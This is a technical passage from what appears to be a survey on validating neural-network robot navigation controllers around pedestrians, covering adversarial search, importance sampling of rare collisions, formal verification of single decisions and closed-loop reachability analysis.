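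The gap may exist partly because current research controllers already fail often in random tests, so a search would be more useful for explaining collisions than for finding them. For example, Malmir and colleagues also trained a version of their controller only with crowds of seven. In tests with ten people, this version hit pedestrians in 15.4% of episodes, slightly less often than the original, but it hit the walls more often in smaller crowds. A search could show whether the same pedestrian movements make both versions fail, and how small a swerve can cause a failure.

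The size of the search is a harder obstacle. An adversary in CrowdNav++ would have to choose two accelerations for each of 20 people at each of 200 steps, or 8,000 numbers per episode. The largest problem in Delecki and colleagues' comparison had 1,200, and the crosswalk adversary controlled at most two people. A tester could let the adversary control only the two or three pedestrians nearest the robot, but the search would then miss failures in which someone further away blocks the robot's escape.

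The simulated people also usually follow a rule such as ORCA, so the adversary would add disturbances to that rule. The most probable failure would then be the smallest departure from ORCA that causes contact. But real people depart from ORCA all the time, so a large departure, which would count as improbable, might be ordinary behaviour on a busy street.

A validator can measure how often such a search misses flaws by planting some first. Huck, Ledermann and Kröger knew that tree search had missed 1 flaw in 60 runs because colleagues had planted the flaws. A validator could do the same with a neural controller, for example by making it ignore pedestrians who approach from one side and then checking whether the search finds the flaw. If the search finds most planted flaws of many kinds but finds nothing in the real controller, that is some evidence that the real controller has no flaws like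 those planted, though only under the same pedestrian model.

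## Estimating the probability of rare collisions

Neither a list of failures nor the share of search runs that end in a collision shows how often a robot will hit someone. When Warner and colleagues ran their trained AST adversary with the truck's cut-in distance 5 m longer and 5 m shorter, every episode ended in a collision. To get a failure rate from such runs, a validator can use importance sampling, which makes the necessary correction for how much more often the search produces each failure than the pedestrian model would.

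### Weighting each failure

Let p(x) be the probability density of a disturbance trajectory x under the pedestrian model, and let F(x) be 1 if x ends in contact and 0 otherwise. The failure probability is

P = ∫ F(x) p(x) dx.

Now choose a second distribution q, called the proposal, that produces dangerous encounters more often. Multiplying and dividing by q gives

P = ∫ F(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · q(x) dx,

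which is an average over encounters drawn from q. The validator therefore draws N encounters from q, simulates them, and computes

P̂ = (1/N) Σ F(xᵢ) w(xᵢ), where w(x) = p(x)/q(x).

A failure that q produces 1,000 times as often as p does counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average over many repeats of the test, as long as q can produce every failure that p can.

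The estimate from one test can still be far from P. Its variance is (E[F·w²] − P²)/N, where E is the average under q, so a few failures with very large weights can make the estimate inaccurate. The ideal proposal would draw only failures, in proportion to p. Every weight would then equal P and the variance would be zero, but building that proposal requires already knowing P.

Importance sampling is harder for long encounters. As Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer explain in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), the variance grows roughly exponentially with the number of random quantities unless the proposal is well designed. Suppose q makes the standard deviation of every normal draw 20% too large, including draws that have no effect on contact. Each such draw raises the average squared weight by 5%. Four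 of them raise it by 22%, and 500 multiply it by about 40 billion. A good proposal for a crowd therefore keeps the original distributions for most of the pedestrians, which is risky if one of them does affect whether contact occurs.

### The encounter in 1,000 runs

For our encounter, we can centre the four accelerations on the most probable failing sequence found earlier and keep the standard deviation at 0.2 m/s². About half of the runs then end in contact. A run that follows the central sequence exactly has a weight of 1/4,080, and runs with larger drifts have smaller weights.

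With 1,000 runs, the estimated collision probability is about 2.3 in 100,000, with a standard error of 7% of the true value. Plain Monte Carlo testing would need about 9.6 million runs for the same precision, because its relative standard error is √((1 − P)/(N·P)), where P is the collision probability and N is the number of runs.

### Missing half of the risk

Adding a second pedestrian, who mirrors the first on the other side of the robot and moves independently, doubles the true failure probability from 2.27 to 4.55 in 100,000. The validator might shift only the first pedestrian's accelerations and draw the second's from the unchanged model.

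The proposal can still produce every failure, so the estimate remains unbiased. But there is a 98% chance that the second pedestrian never touches the robot in 1,000 runs. When that happens, the estimate is about 2.3 in 100,000 with an apparent error of 7%, and its 95% interval, roughly 2.0 to 2.6 in 100,000, excludes the true value.

Even if the second pedestrian did touch the robot in one run, that run would typically have a weight of about 1/4,080 and raise the estimate by only 1%. Half of the missing probability comes from encounters in which the first pedestrian drifts away from the robot while the second walks into it. This proposal produces such an encounter about once in two billion runs, with a weight above 4,080, so one of them among 1,000 runs would push the estimated probability above 4, when a probability cannot exceed 1. Reaching 7% precision with this proposal would take some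 40 trillion runs, compared with 4.8 million for plain Monte Carlo.

To fix this, the validator samples from a mixture of two proposals, shifting the first pedestrian in half of the runs and the second in the other half. Each run's weight is p divided by the average of the two proposal densities, regardless of which proposal produced the run. A thousand runs then give 7% precision again.

In *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue that a proposal can often miss the less likely kinds of failure without harm in practice, even though the theoretical variance explodes. In one test, a random walk could cross a limit at any of ten steps. A proposal aimed at the most likely crossing estimated the probability at 9.15 in 100 million, and one aimed at all ten estimated it at 9.23 in 100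 million, with a confidence interval twice as wide. If our second pedestrian started 1.7 m from the robot's line instead of 1.5 m, a proposal that missed collisions with that person would lower the estimate by less than 2%. The argument does not cover failures that are equally likely, like the mirrored pair, and Bai and colleagues warn of underestimation. In a crowd, many kinds of failure that each contribute little to the probability could also add up.

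### Checking an estimate

The usual diagnostic is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which is the number of equally weighted runs that would be as informative as the weighted ones. In our encounter, about 500 failing runs have an effective size of about 180. A value near 1 would mean that a single run dominates the estimate. The algorithm in Helal and Elvira (2025), *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, evens out the weights whenever the effective size falls below half the number of samples. But this diagnostic uses only the failures that the test has found, so it would also be about 180 in the test that missed the second pedestrian.

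Independent restarts from different initial proposals can reveal a missed kind of failure if their estimates disagree. Agreement is weaker evidence that nothing was missed, because runs can also agree when each has missed a kind of failure. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer tested the cross-entropy method, a standard way to build proposals, on a balancing pendulum that could fall left or right. The method sampled falls in only one direction. Over ten trials, its estimates were 54% too low on average but varied by only about 5 percentage points.

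The validator can also look at near misses in ordinary runs, which takes little computation. In 1,000 unshifted runs of the two-pedestrian encounter, about ten people on each side would drift at least 0.53 m towards the robot, enough to show that both sides matter. The validator can then count such near misses as failures, estimate their rate with both methods, and check whether the results agree.

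### Building a proposal

We derived our proposal distribution algebraically, which isn't possible once the controller reacts. Corso and colleagues describe the cross-entropy method, which instead learns the proposal distribution over several rounds.

1. Start with a proposal close to the pedestrian model and simulate a batch of encounters.
2. Set a temporary failure threshold that a fixed share of the runs meets, usually between 1% and 20%.
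3. Fit the proposal to those runs, weighting each by p/q.
4. Repeat until the threshold reaches actual failure.

If we set the share to 10% and adjust only the means, our encounter takes three rounds. The temporary threshold is a drift of 0.29 m in the first round and 0.70 m in the second. In the third, about 22% of runs end in contact.

Subset simulation, also called multilevel splitting, needs no formula for the proposal. It expresses the failure probability as a product of larger probabilities: the chance of drifting 0.29 m, the chance of reaching 0.53 m given 0.29 m, and so on. After each batch, it copies the runs that came closest to failure, then changes each copy at random while keeping it consistent with the pedestrian model and at or above the current level. In our encounter, four levels with a probability of 10% each and a final level with 23% multiply to 2.3 in 100,000. However,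 the copies resemble each other, and too few samples at any level can distort the product.

Mixtures can cover several kinds of failure at once, but they are difficult to fit in high dimensions. With 202 random quantities, each ordinary Gaussian component needs more than 20,000 numbers to describe its spread. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (Kruse, Schlichting and Kochenderfer, 2025) instead describes the spread along a few main directions.

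Another approach searches the latent space of a generative model. In *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows*, Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues (2025) train a reversible neural network to turn draws from a simple normal distribution into realistic simulation outcomes. They then fit the proposal distribution in the latent space, where the normal draws lie and where thin or curved failure regions should be easier to cover.

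Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer use a neural network as the proposal. At each step, it takes the current state and outputs the mean and spread of the next disturbance, so the disturbances can respond to the encounter as it unfolds. A trajectory's weight is the product of p/q over its steps. To train the network, they keep a collection of trajectories, replace them with more suitable ones, giving partial credit to near misses, and then fit the network to the collection.

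### Results on vehicles, robots and test functions

The table covers simulated vehicles and robots from these three studies. Each error is an average over repeated tests, shown with its spread. The last column shows the standard error that plain Monte Carlo would have with the same number of simulations. For the latent-space rows, that is the number of simulations used to train the generative model.

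| System | Proposal | Dimensions | Failures per 100,000 | Simulations | Error | Plain Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car and pedestrian at a crosswalk | state-dependent | 500 | 5.9 | 50,000 | −2 ± 13% | ±58% |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | state-dependent | 40 | 2.2 | 50,000 | −5 ± 27% | ±95% |
| Fighter jet avoiding the ground | state-dependent | 1,200 | 6.6 | 50,000 | +6 ± 10% | ±55% |
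| Fighter jet with drifting sensors | low-rank mixture | 202 | 61 | 69,000 | −49 ± 62% | ±15% |
| Wheeled robot | latent space | 3 | 720 | 100,000 | +48 ± 8% | ±4% |
| Racing car in a corner | latent space | 8 | 620 | 500,000 | −4 ± 1% | ±2% |
| Fighter jet with varied starts | latent space | 12 | 430 | 1,000,000 | −61.5 ± 0.1% | ±1.5% |

The crosswalk result is the most relevant here. Its 2% error is indistinguishable from zero, because the reference value came from 10 million ordinary runs and has a standard error of about 4%. The cross-entropy method's estimate was 22% too low on the same problem. However, the car followed the same hand-written rule as in the earlier crosswalk studies and faced one pedestrian. None of the systems in the table combined a neural controller with pedestrians.

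Failures in the last four rows are common enough for plain Monte Carlo to work well, so counting failures in the same number of ordinary simulations would probably have given a more accurate estimate. In the last row, 20 repetitions gave nearly identical estimates that were less than half the true rate, so a small spread is poor evidence of accuracy.

Results look better on mathematical test functions and an idealised oscillator. These problems had 40 to 200 dimensions and failure probabilities just under 1 in 1,000. Using 30,000 samples, the low-rank mixtures estimated these probabilities to within 3% on average. Ordinary mixtures fitted by the cross-entropy method underestimated them by more than 99% on every problem.

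Helal and Elvira combine subset levels with several proposals and test them only on mathematical functions. One function had a failure probability of 6.4 in 100,000 and four separate failure regions. Their method found all four, while a rival method found two. Another function adds up normal draws and fails when the sum crosses a limit, like our encounter but with up to 100 draws. With 80 draws and a true probability of 23 in 100,000, the two versions of their method estimated 21 and 25 in 100,000. An older subset method with a single proposal estimated 5.6 in a trillion, about 40 million times too low. Because the failure probabilities of such functions are known, a validator could use them to check an estimator before using it on a robot.

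### A guarantee for a finite number of runs

Engineers also use importance sampling to estimate the risk of near mid-air collisions. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) cautions that these estimates provide no guarantee, because they may not include every scenario. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) provides a statistical guarantee that holds even when the proposal distribution is poor.

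They draw a share α of the runs from a distribution aimed at failures and the rest from the original model. Because q is then at least (1 − α)p everywhere, no weight can exceed W = 1/(1 − α). With probability at least 1 − β, the true failure probability is at most

P̂ + √(2V·ln(2/β)/N) + 7W·ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1)),

where V is the sample variance of the weighted results.

In a simulated cruise-control problem with a failure probability of 0.845%, the bound approached the true value faster than a bound from plain Monte Carlo did. For a simulated 12-dimensional quadrotor drone with a failure probability of about 1.37%, a million runs gave a bound of 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from plain Monte Carlo. Both bounds allowed a one-in-a-million chance of error.

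The guarantee is less useful in our encounter, where contact is hundreds of times rarer than those failures. At 95% confidence, the last term is at least 8.6/N for any α. With 1,000 runs, the bound cannot fall below 0.86%, almost 400 times the true rate. It must be this high because the runs might have missed a failure like the second pedestrian's. A plain test without failures gives a bound of 3/N, and in our encounter the two approaches give equally tight bounds only at about a million runs. A validator can use importance sampling to get a good estimate from few runs, but proving a very low rate to a regulator still takes many.

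### The tails of the pedestrian model

Every weight contains p(x), so the estimate depends on the probability that the pedestrian model assigns to unusual movements. *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation* (2024) identifies this as the main problem with the input model. Data are usually sufficient to fit the middle of a distribution but provide little information about its tails, which can strongly affect the result.

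Suppose that 1% of the pedestrians in our encounter are erratic, and their accelerations have a standard deviation of 0.4 m/s² instead of 0.2. The standard deviation for the whole population rises only from 0.200 to 0.203 m/s², too little to detect in a modest set of recordings. But the failure probability rises tenfold, to 23 in 100,000, and the erratic 1% account for nine out of ten contacts. The 7% standard error does not include this uncertainty about pedestrian behavior.

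Warner and colleagues avoid measuring the tails of the sensor noise by using a distribution that represents the worst noise the truck's specification allows. A sensor that meets the specification should be at least as safe as the test suggests. This method doesn't work for pedestrians because nobody can write such a specification for their behavior.

A validator can at least measure how much the estimate depends on the tails of the pedestrian model by recomputing the weights for a different model. The simulated encounters do not depend on p, so the validator can store and reuse them without running the simulator again. This works only if the original proposal was wide enough to cover the new model's tails. Our proposal, with a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s², is too narrow for the erratic pedestrians, so the reweighted estimate would have infinite variance.

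## Proving properties of the network's single decisions

The methods described so far test the robot in a simulator, whereas verification software uses the network's weights to prove a statement about every input in a given range. The simplest form, open-loop verification, proves that no sensor reading in the range makes the network give a forbidden command. The proof covers a single decision and does not account for how the robot or the pedestrian moves.

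### A property for a person close ahead

*Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi and colleagues, 2022) defines such properties for the TurtleBot3, a small research robot that navigates without a map. Its network receives seven laser distance readings, spaced 30° apart with a range of 1 m, and the target's direction and distance. It scores three commands: move 5 cm forward, turn 30° left or turn 30° right. The robot carries out the command with the highest score.

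A robot with someone directly in front of it should turn rather than drive forward. As a formal property, this has two parts.

- **Region:** the front reading is between 0.135 and 0.185 m, the other six are between 0.2 and 1 m, and the target may lie in any direction but not right next to the robot.
- **Forbidden command:** "forward" has the highest score.

The laser measures distance from the robot's centre, so a reading of 0.135 m means the robot is practically touching an obstacle. The limit of 0.2 m on the other readings ensures the robot has room to turn. The laser readings don't distinguish a person from a box, so the property applies to both.

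A verifier looks for a counterexample, an input in the region that produces the forbidden command. If one exists, the verifier returns it with the result "SAT" (satisfiable). If none exists, the result is "UNSAT" (unsatisfiable), which means the property holds.

### Interval bounds and linear bounds

A network with one input and two neurons is enough to show how such proofs work:

y = max(0, x − 1.0) − max(0, x − 1.2).

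Here x is the clear distance to the nearest person in metres, and y is the commanded speed in m/s. The function max(0, z), called a ReLU, is also the nonlinear step in the TurtleBot networks. The claim is that y never exceeds 0.3 m/s when x is between 0.8 and 1.6 m.

Interval arithmetic carries the range of x through the network one operation at a time. The first term lies between 0 and 0.6, and the second between 0 and 0.4. Subtracting the second from the first gives a range for y of −0.4 to 0.6, which does not prove the property. For y to reach 0.6, x would have to be 1.6 m in the first term and at most 1.2 m in the second. Interval arithmetic allows this because it does not track that both terms use the same x.

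Linear bounds do keep track of it, by enclosing each neuron between two straight lines in x. If the input z of a ReLU ranges from a negative value l to a positive value u, then max(0, z) lies below the line u(z − l)/(u − l) and above every line αz with α between 0 and 1. For our network this gives

y ≤ 0.75(x − 0.8) − α(x − 1.2).

The verifier can choose any α in that range. With α = 0 the bound is 0.6, and with α = 1 it is 0.4. With α = 0.75, x cancels out and the bound is exactly 0.3, which proves the claim with no margin. The leading verifiers search for good slopes in much the same way, but over thousands of neurons at once.

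Splitting the input range gives a tighter result because interval bounds become more accurate as the range narrows, as Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) explain in *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The table shows the effect of splitting at 1.2 m.

| Range of x | Method | Bound on y | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8–1.6 m | intervals | −0.4 to 0.6 | undecided |
| 0.8–1.2 m | intervals | 0 to 0.2 | proved |
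| 1.2–1.6 m | intervals | −0.2 to 0.6 | undecided |
| 1.2–1.6 m | linear bounds | exactly 0.2 | proved |

In the right half, both ReLUs have positive inputs, so they are straight lines and the linear bounds are exact: (x − 1.0) − (x − 1.2) = 0.2. The true maximum is therefore 0.2 m/s. Intervals alone would also prove the claim if we cut the right half into four pieces. But the number of boxes grows quickly with the number of inputs. Cutting each of the TurtleBot's nine inputs into five pieces would give nearly two million boxes.

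### Exact encodings and branch-and-bound

A verifier can also describe the network exactly. In a mixed-integer program, which is an optimisation problem where some variables must be whole numbers, each ReLU h = max(0, z) gets a switch d that is either 0 or 1:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·d, h ≤ z − l(1 − d).

Under these conditions, h must be 0 when d = 0 and equal z when d = 1. Our network has two switches, which give four combinations. One is impossible because x cannot be both below 1.0 and above 1.2. In the other three, y is 0, x − 1.0 or 0.2, so the maximum is again 0.2. Satisfiability solvers treat the same cases as logical alternatives and search for one consistent combination in which the network breaks the property.

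The number of combinations doubles with every neuron, so the TurtleBot networks, with 32 ReLUs, have about 4.3 billion. The general problem is NP-complete, so every known exact method can take exponentially long in the worst case.

Branch-and-bound avoids most of the combinations by calculating bounds first.

1. Calculate bounds for the whole region. If they prove the property, stop.
2. Otherwise, split the region in two, either by halving the range of an input or by fixing one ReLU as on or off.
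3. Calculate bounds for each part and discard the parts where they prove the property.
4. Keep splitting the remaining parts until none are left, a counterexample turns up or time runs out.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time. Interval bounds without splitting are sound but incomplete, as the undecided rows in the table show. Random sampling of inputs can find counterexamples, but treating a sample without any as a proof would be unsound.

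### Choosing among 780 navigation networks

Amir and colleagues trained 780 TurtleBot networks, 260 with each of three reinforcement learning algorithms. They kept only networks that had succeeded in at least 96% of training episodes, so success rates gave little reason to prefer one over another. They then used the verifier Marabou to check six properties of each network.

Three properties concerned a collision in the next step or two, with an obstacle straight ahead, slightly to the left or slightly to the right. The other three concerned endless loops, in which the robot keeps alternating between right and left turns or keeps spinning in one direction. A loop involves several decisions, so checking for one requires knowing how each turn changes the readings. Amir and colleagues made this easy by spacing the laser beams 30° apart, the same angle as each of the robot's turns. After a turn,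 six of the seven readings shift by one place. This works only if the robot turns on the spot and nothing around it moves, so it would not work with pedestrians.

| Training algorithm | Violated a collision property | Could alternate right and left forever | Could spin forever (share of completed checks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDQN | 260 of 260 | 260 of 260 | 44.8% |
| Reinforce | 256 of 260 | 145 of 260 | 30.7% |
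| PPO | 236 of 260 | 214 of 260 | 12.4% |

Of the networks tested, 752 violated at least one collision property, and 778 violated at least one of the six properties. The two that violated none were both trained with PPO. To choose between them, Amir and colleagues used the verifier to find how far away an obstacle had to be before each network would drive the robot towards it. The distance was just over 0.42 m for one network and 0.88 m for the other. They preferred the first, because an overcautious robot takes longer routes and may never reach a target near an obstacle. A validator might well prefer the second for a robot that works around people.

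The collision checks usually took seconds, while the checks for spinning covered 12 decisions and usually took hours. Almost 10% of all checks reached the 12-hour limit, all of them for spinning. A faster method, which follows the network's gradient towards bad inputs, found only 1,421 of the 2,126 collision violations. Tests on a real robot confirmed that networks with violations behaved badly.

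The two networks that passed have a weaker guarantee than these results suggest. Amir and colleagues counted a violation only if the forbidden command scored highest by a clear margin. They set that margin so that 75% of a network's ordinary decisions fell below it. A network that passed might therefore still drive into an obstacle when "forward" scores only slightly higher than the other commands. This rule made the comparison between algorithms fairer, but a safety claim needs a check with no margin.

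This 2022 work was on very small networks, with 483 parameters each, and it left moving obstacles to future research.

### Unsafe inputs that ordinary driving misses

Later studies measured how much of an input region is unsafe. In their analysis of adversarial inputs, Corsi and colleagues trained 25 networks to move around a simulated grid. Each ran for 500 episodes, or about 120,000 actions, without a collision. Verification still found unsafe inputs, which made up 0.05 to 0.09% of the input range, depending on the random seed. When the researchers started the simulation near these inputs, 1.1 to 2.1% of runs ended in a collision.

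These percentages measure how much of the input range is unsafe by volume. If the robots had visited the whole range evenly, 120,000 actions would have included about 60 to 110 unsafe inputs, but they evidently visited the unsafe parts much less often. As with evenly spread tests, the unsafe share is therefore not a collision rate.

Sampling inputs from the region is much faster than proof. Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023) compared the two in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, using partly trained navigation networks and properties such as "if an obstacle is close in front, do not go forward". On average, the formal method took 157 s and found 76.5% of the region unsafe, while an estimate from 10,000 samples took 0.06 s and gave 76.2%. Sampling is therefore a sensible first check, because it can rule out a network this unsafe without a proof. But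 by the 3/n rule, up to 0.03% of the region could still be unsafe even after 10,000 samples without a violation.

### Using a shield where the proof fails

If nearly every network has some unsafe inputs, rejecting every such network leaves almost nothing to deploy. One alternative is to add a shield, a separate program that checks each command while the robot is running and replaces any that would break a safety rule. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) uses verification to decide when the shield has to be on.

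The researchers trained more than 250 networks for each of two navigation tasks and kept the best five for each. In the simpler task, Particle World, none of the five collided in 100 trials, but the verifier found unsafe inputs for all five.

1. Split the input range into boxes and use sampling to label each box as probably safe or unsafe.
2. Verify the probably safe boxes formally, and relabel any that contain a counterexample.
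3. Merge the unsafe boxes, of which there were about 60,000 per network in Particle World, into fewer and larger ones.
4. Turn on the shield only when the current input lies in an unsafe box.

Merging can put some safe inputs in an unsafe box. This adds time but does not weaken the guarantee. The table shows how much longer an episode took to compute with a shield than without one.

| Task | Shield always on | Guided shield | Time the guided shield was on |
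|---|---|---|---|
| Particle World | 31 to 40 times | 13 to 22 times | 29–45% |
| Mapless navigation | 4.4 to 4.8 times | 1.5 to 3.6 times | 1–62% |

The formal checks for Particle World took between 1.4 and 2.3 hours per network. For mapless navigation, the more realistic task, Corsi and colleagues skipped the formal step to save time. The boxes where the shield stayed off were therefore only probably safe, and the faster runs in that row have no formal proof of safety.

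Shielding also requires a model that predicts the result of each command. An engineer can write such a model for a robot among fixed obstacles. Among pedestrians, the result depends partly on what people do next, so the shield's guarantee would still depend on a pedestrian model.

### Network sizes and solved problems

Verifiers have improved greatly since the TurtleBot study. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports the results of an annual contest. The networks ranged from about 100 to 138 million parameters. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound on a graphics card. It solved 2,575 of the 2,699 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,493 and finding a counterexample in 1,082.

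The table shows its results on five sets of problems, two of which (the vision transformers and VGGNet16) came from a second track.

| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 125 |
| MetaRoom, indoor robot vision | 0.5–7.4 million | 100 | 99 |
| TinyImageNet, image recognition | 3.6 million | 200 | 175 |
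| VGGNet16, image recognition | 138 million | 18 | 18 |

ACAS Xu is the most similar of these to a navigation controller that takes a few distance readings. The original researchers needed up to several days to solve some of its problems and never finished others, but in 2025 three tools solved all 186 with a limit of about two minutes per problem. A controller the size of the TurtleBot's should no longer be too large for proving a property of its single decisions.

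Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The vision transformers were tiny compared with VGGNet16, but their attention layers are harder to bound than ReLUs. The size of the input region also matters. The MetaRoom problems involve checking whether a network still recognises an object after the camera moves slightly, by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre. A pavement robot's camera moves much further than that between two frames, so these proofs are still far from covering a camera-based controller in normal use.

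The contest also tests whether the verifiers can be trusted. In one set of 50 problems, every property was false, but the counterexamples were hard to find with ordinary searches. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, while two other tools wrongly reported proofs for 12 and 18 of the properties. A verifier's code can have a bug even if the theory behind it is sound, so it makes sense to check a safety claim with two independently written verifiers.

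Rounding is another source of error. Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, and the organisers found counterexamples that worked on one machine and not on another. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe stricter rules for such cases in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, but they acknowledge that no rule settles the closest ones. The linear bound of exactly 0.3 in our small example would be such a case, while the bound of 0.2 leaves a comfortable margin. α,β-CROWN also won the 2026 contest, which introduced a format for properties that involve several uses of the same network. Multi-step proofs need this format.

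### Readings that the region leaves out

A proof covers only the readings in its region, and people write these regions by hand. The region for a person close ahead, for example, leaves out some scenes with a person close ahead. If the pedestrian from our encounter, a disc of radius 0.25 m, stands with its nearest point 0.15 m in front of the robot's centre, the front beam reads 0.15 m and the two neighbouring beams also hit the disc, at 0.196 m. Those two readings are just below the region's lower limit of 0.2 m, so the proof does not cover the scene. For a pedestrian of this shape straight ahead, it covers only front readings above about 0.152 m. The properties for obstacles to the left and right do not cover the missing scenes either.

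Marchesini and colleagues saw the same problem in practice. On average, fewer than one of their hand-written properties applied to each unsafe state that a robot reached in training, so no property covered some of these states. They added a new property around each unsafe state as it occurred.

A region can also include readings that no real scene would produce. The property treats the seven beams as independent, so it includes cases where the front beam reads 0.14 m and both neighbours read 1 m, which a leg could cause but a torso could not. A network that fails only on impossible readings may be safe, so a validator should try to reconstruct each counterexample as a scene in the simulator before rejecting the network.

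### Safe decisions and unsafe encounters

The controller in our encounter always holds 1.5 m/s. A verifier would immediately find, without a pedestrian model, that the controller violates the claim from the small example that the commanded speed stays at or below 0.3 m/s when a person is 0.8 to 1.6 m away. But a pedestrian who walks straight on is 0.91 m from the robot's edge at the 2 s check, so nearly every encounter violates the claim, while only one in 44,000 ends in contact.

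A controller can also satisfy the property and still hit someone. Suppose it commands 1.5 m/s when nobody is within 1.6 m and at most 0.3 m/s at any shorter distance, and a pedestrian walks straight towards the robot at 1.4 m/s. When the gap falls to 1.6 m, the robot starts braking at 1.5 m/s², and 0.67 s later the two collide with the robot still moving at 0.5 m/s. Every command satisfied the property, but the robot could not slow down in time, and the pedestrian covered more than half of the gap.

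The limit of 1.6 m was too short, because the passive-safety formula from Mitsch and colleagues requires a gap of 2.44 m for this robot. The required gap depends on how the robot and the pedestrian move after the decision, so it could not have been found by analyzing the network alone.

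## Proving safety of the robot and pedestrian moving together

Closed-loop verification proves a property of the network and the moving robot together over many time steps. The software analyzes a set of encounters at once, covering every starting position and pedestrian movement that the claim allows. The reachable set at a given time contains every state, such as the positions and speeds of the robot and pedestrian, that can occur in these encounters. If it never overlaps with the collision set, the states in which the two touch, none of the encounters ends in contact.

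### Following a set through the loop

*A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) describes a simple procedure that works with any tool for bounding a network's output.

1. Divide the possible states into small cells and mark the cells where the system may start.
2. For each marked cell, find every command that the network could give somewhere in the cell.
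3. Apply each of these commands to the whole cell using the equations of motion. This gives a region that contains every possible next state.
4. Mark all the cells that overlap with these regions. They form the reachable set for the next step.
5. Repeat until the end of the claim, checking at each step whether a marked cell overlaps with the collision set.

They tested the procedure on a standard task, driving an underpowered car up a hill. The state consists only of the car's position and speed, but the proof needed 341,523 cells. It showed that the car reaches the top from every starting state, even if disturbances change the engine command by up to a quarter of its full strength. Bounding the network took 73 s with one verifier and 16 hours with another. Testing 100 random points in each cell instead missed one possible command in one cell, which is enough to invalidate a proof.

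A robot's network usually receives sensor readings instead of exact positions, so the proof also needs a model of what the sensors would read in each state. In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems*, Sun, Khedr and Shoukry (2018) built such a model for a robot with a laser scanner. They divided the floor plan into regions where each laser distance changes linearly with the robot's position, then computed the starting states from which the robot never hits an obstacle. The obstacles were fixed polygons. A walking person changes the distances even when the robot stands still, so the regions would also have to depend on the person's position.

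### How over-approximation grows

The marked cells include some states that the system cannot reach. This over-approximation keeps the proof valid, but each step starts from the previous step's enlarged set, so the excess can grow.

Suppose a robot approaches a person who is standing still. Every 0.5 s, its controller sets the speed in m/s to half the gap in metres, so the robot closes a quarter of the gap in each step and never touches the person. The table shows the result of using interval arithmetic to track a gap that starts between 2.0 and 2.4 m.

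| Time | True range of the gap | Range from intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 2.00 to 2.40 m | 2.00 to 2.40 m |
| 0.5 s | 1.50 to 1.80 m | 1.40 to 1.90 m |
| 1.0 s | 1.13 to 1.35 m | 0.93 to 1.55 m |
| 1.5 s | 0.84 to 1.01 m | 0.54 to 1.32 m |
| 2.0 s | 0.63 to 0.76 m | 0.21 to 1.18 m |
| 2.5 s | 0.47 to 0.57 m | −0.09 to 1.13 m |

In the first step, the robot travels between 0.5 and 0.6 m. Interval arithmetic combines the smallest gap with the longest travel, although the robot travels 0.6 m only when the gap is largest. The true range of gaps narrows by a quarter in each step while the calculated range widens by a quarter, and after 2.5 s the calculated range includes contact. If we split the starting range in half and follow each half separately, the proof succeeds at 2.5 s but fails at 3 s. It is better to express every later gap as a formula in the starting gap, which gives the exact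 answer here and linear bounds for a real network.

The same growth occurs with neural controllers. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) computes the states from which a simulated rover's neural network could steer it into an obstacle. It compares its own method, RoVer-CoRe, with NNV 2.0, which in this test enclosed the states in a box at every step. NNV 2.0's set was 1.86 times as large as RoVer-CoRe's for a horizon of 0.5 s and 3.17 times as large for 2.5 s.

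### When the robot can pass on either side

Many tools enclose the reachable set in a single convex shape, which can make a proof fail even when every actual path is clear. A convex shape contains the straight line between any two of its points, so if a robot may pass a person 1 m to the left or 1 m to the right, the shape also contains the person. *Collision Avoidance Verification of Multiagent Systems with Learned Policies* (Dong, Omidshafiei and Everett, 2024) demonstrated this with one agent steering around a stationary one.

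Forward reachability starts from the initial states and follows them through time. Dong and colleagues instead used backward reachability, which starts from the collision set and finds the states that lead to it one step later. They distinguish two sets.

- The backreachable set contains the states from which some permitted actions of the two agents lead to a collision.
- The backprojection set contains the states from which the actions that their controllers actually choose lead to a collision.

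If the backprojection set lies entirely inside the collision set, the agents can collide at the next step only if they are already colliding. Agents that start apart are therefore still apart after one step and, by the same argument, after every later step, so analysing one step proves safety for unlimited time. This proof succeeded in the case where the forward proof had failed.

ReBAR describes the position of one agent relative to the other, so one calculation covers collisions anywhere in the space. It encloses the backprojection set, the relative positions that could lead to a collision in the next step, in a polygon by solving one mixed-integer program for each side. If the polygon extends beyond the collision set, the general proof fails, but the agents can still check their current positions against the polygon as they move. Each check takes about 1.4 ms.

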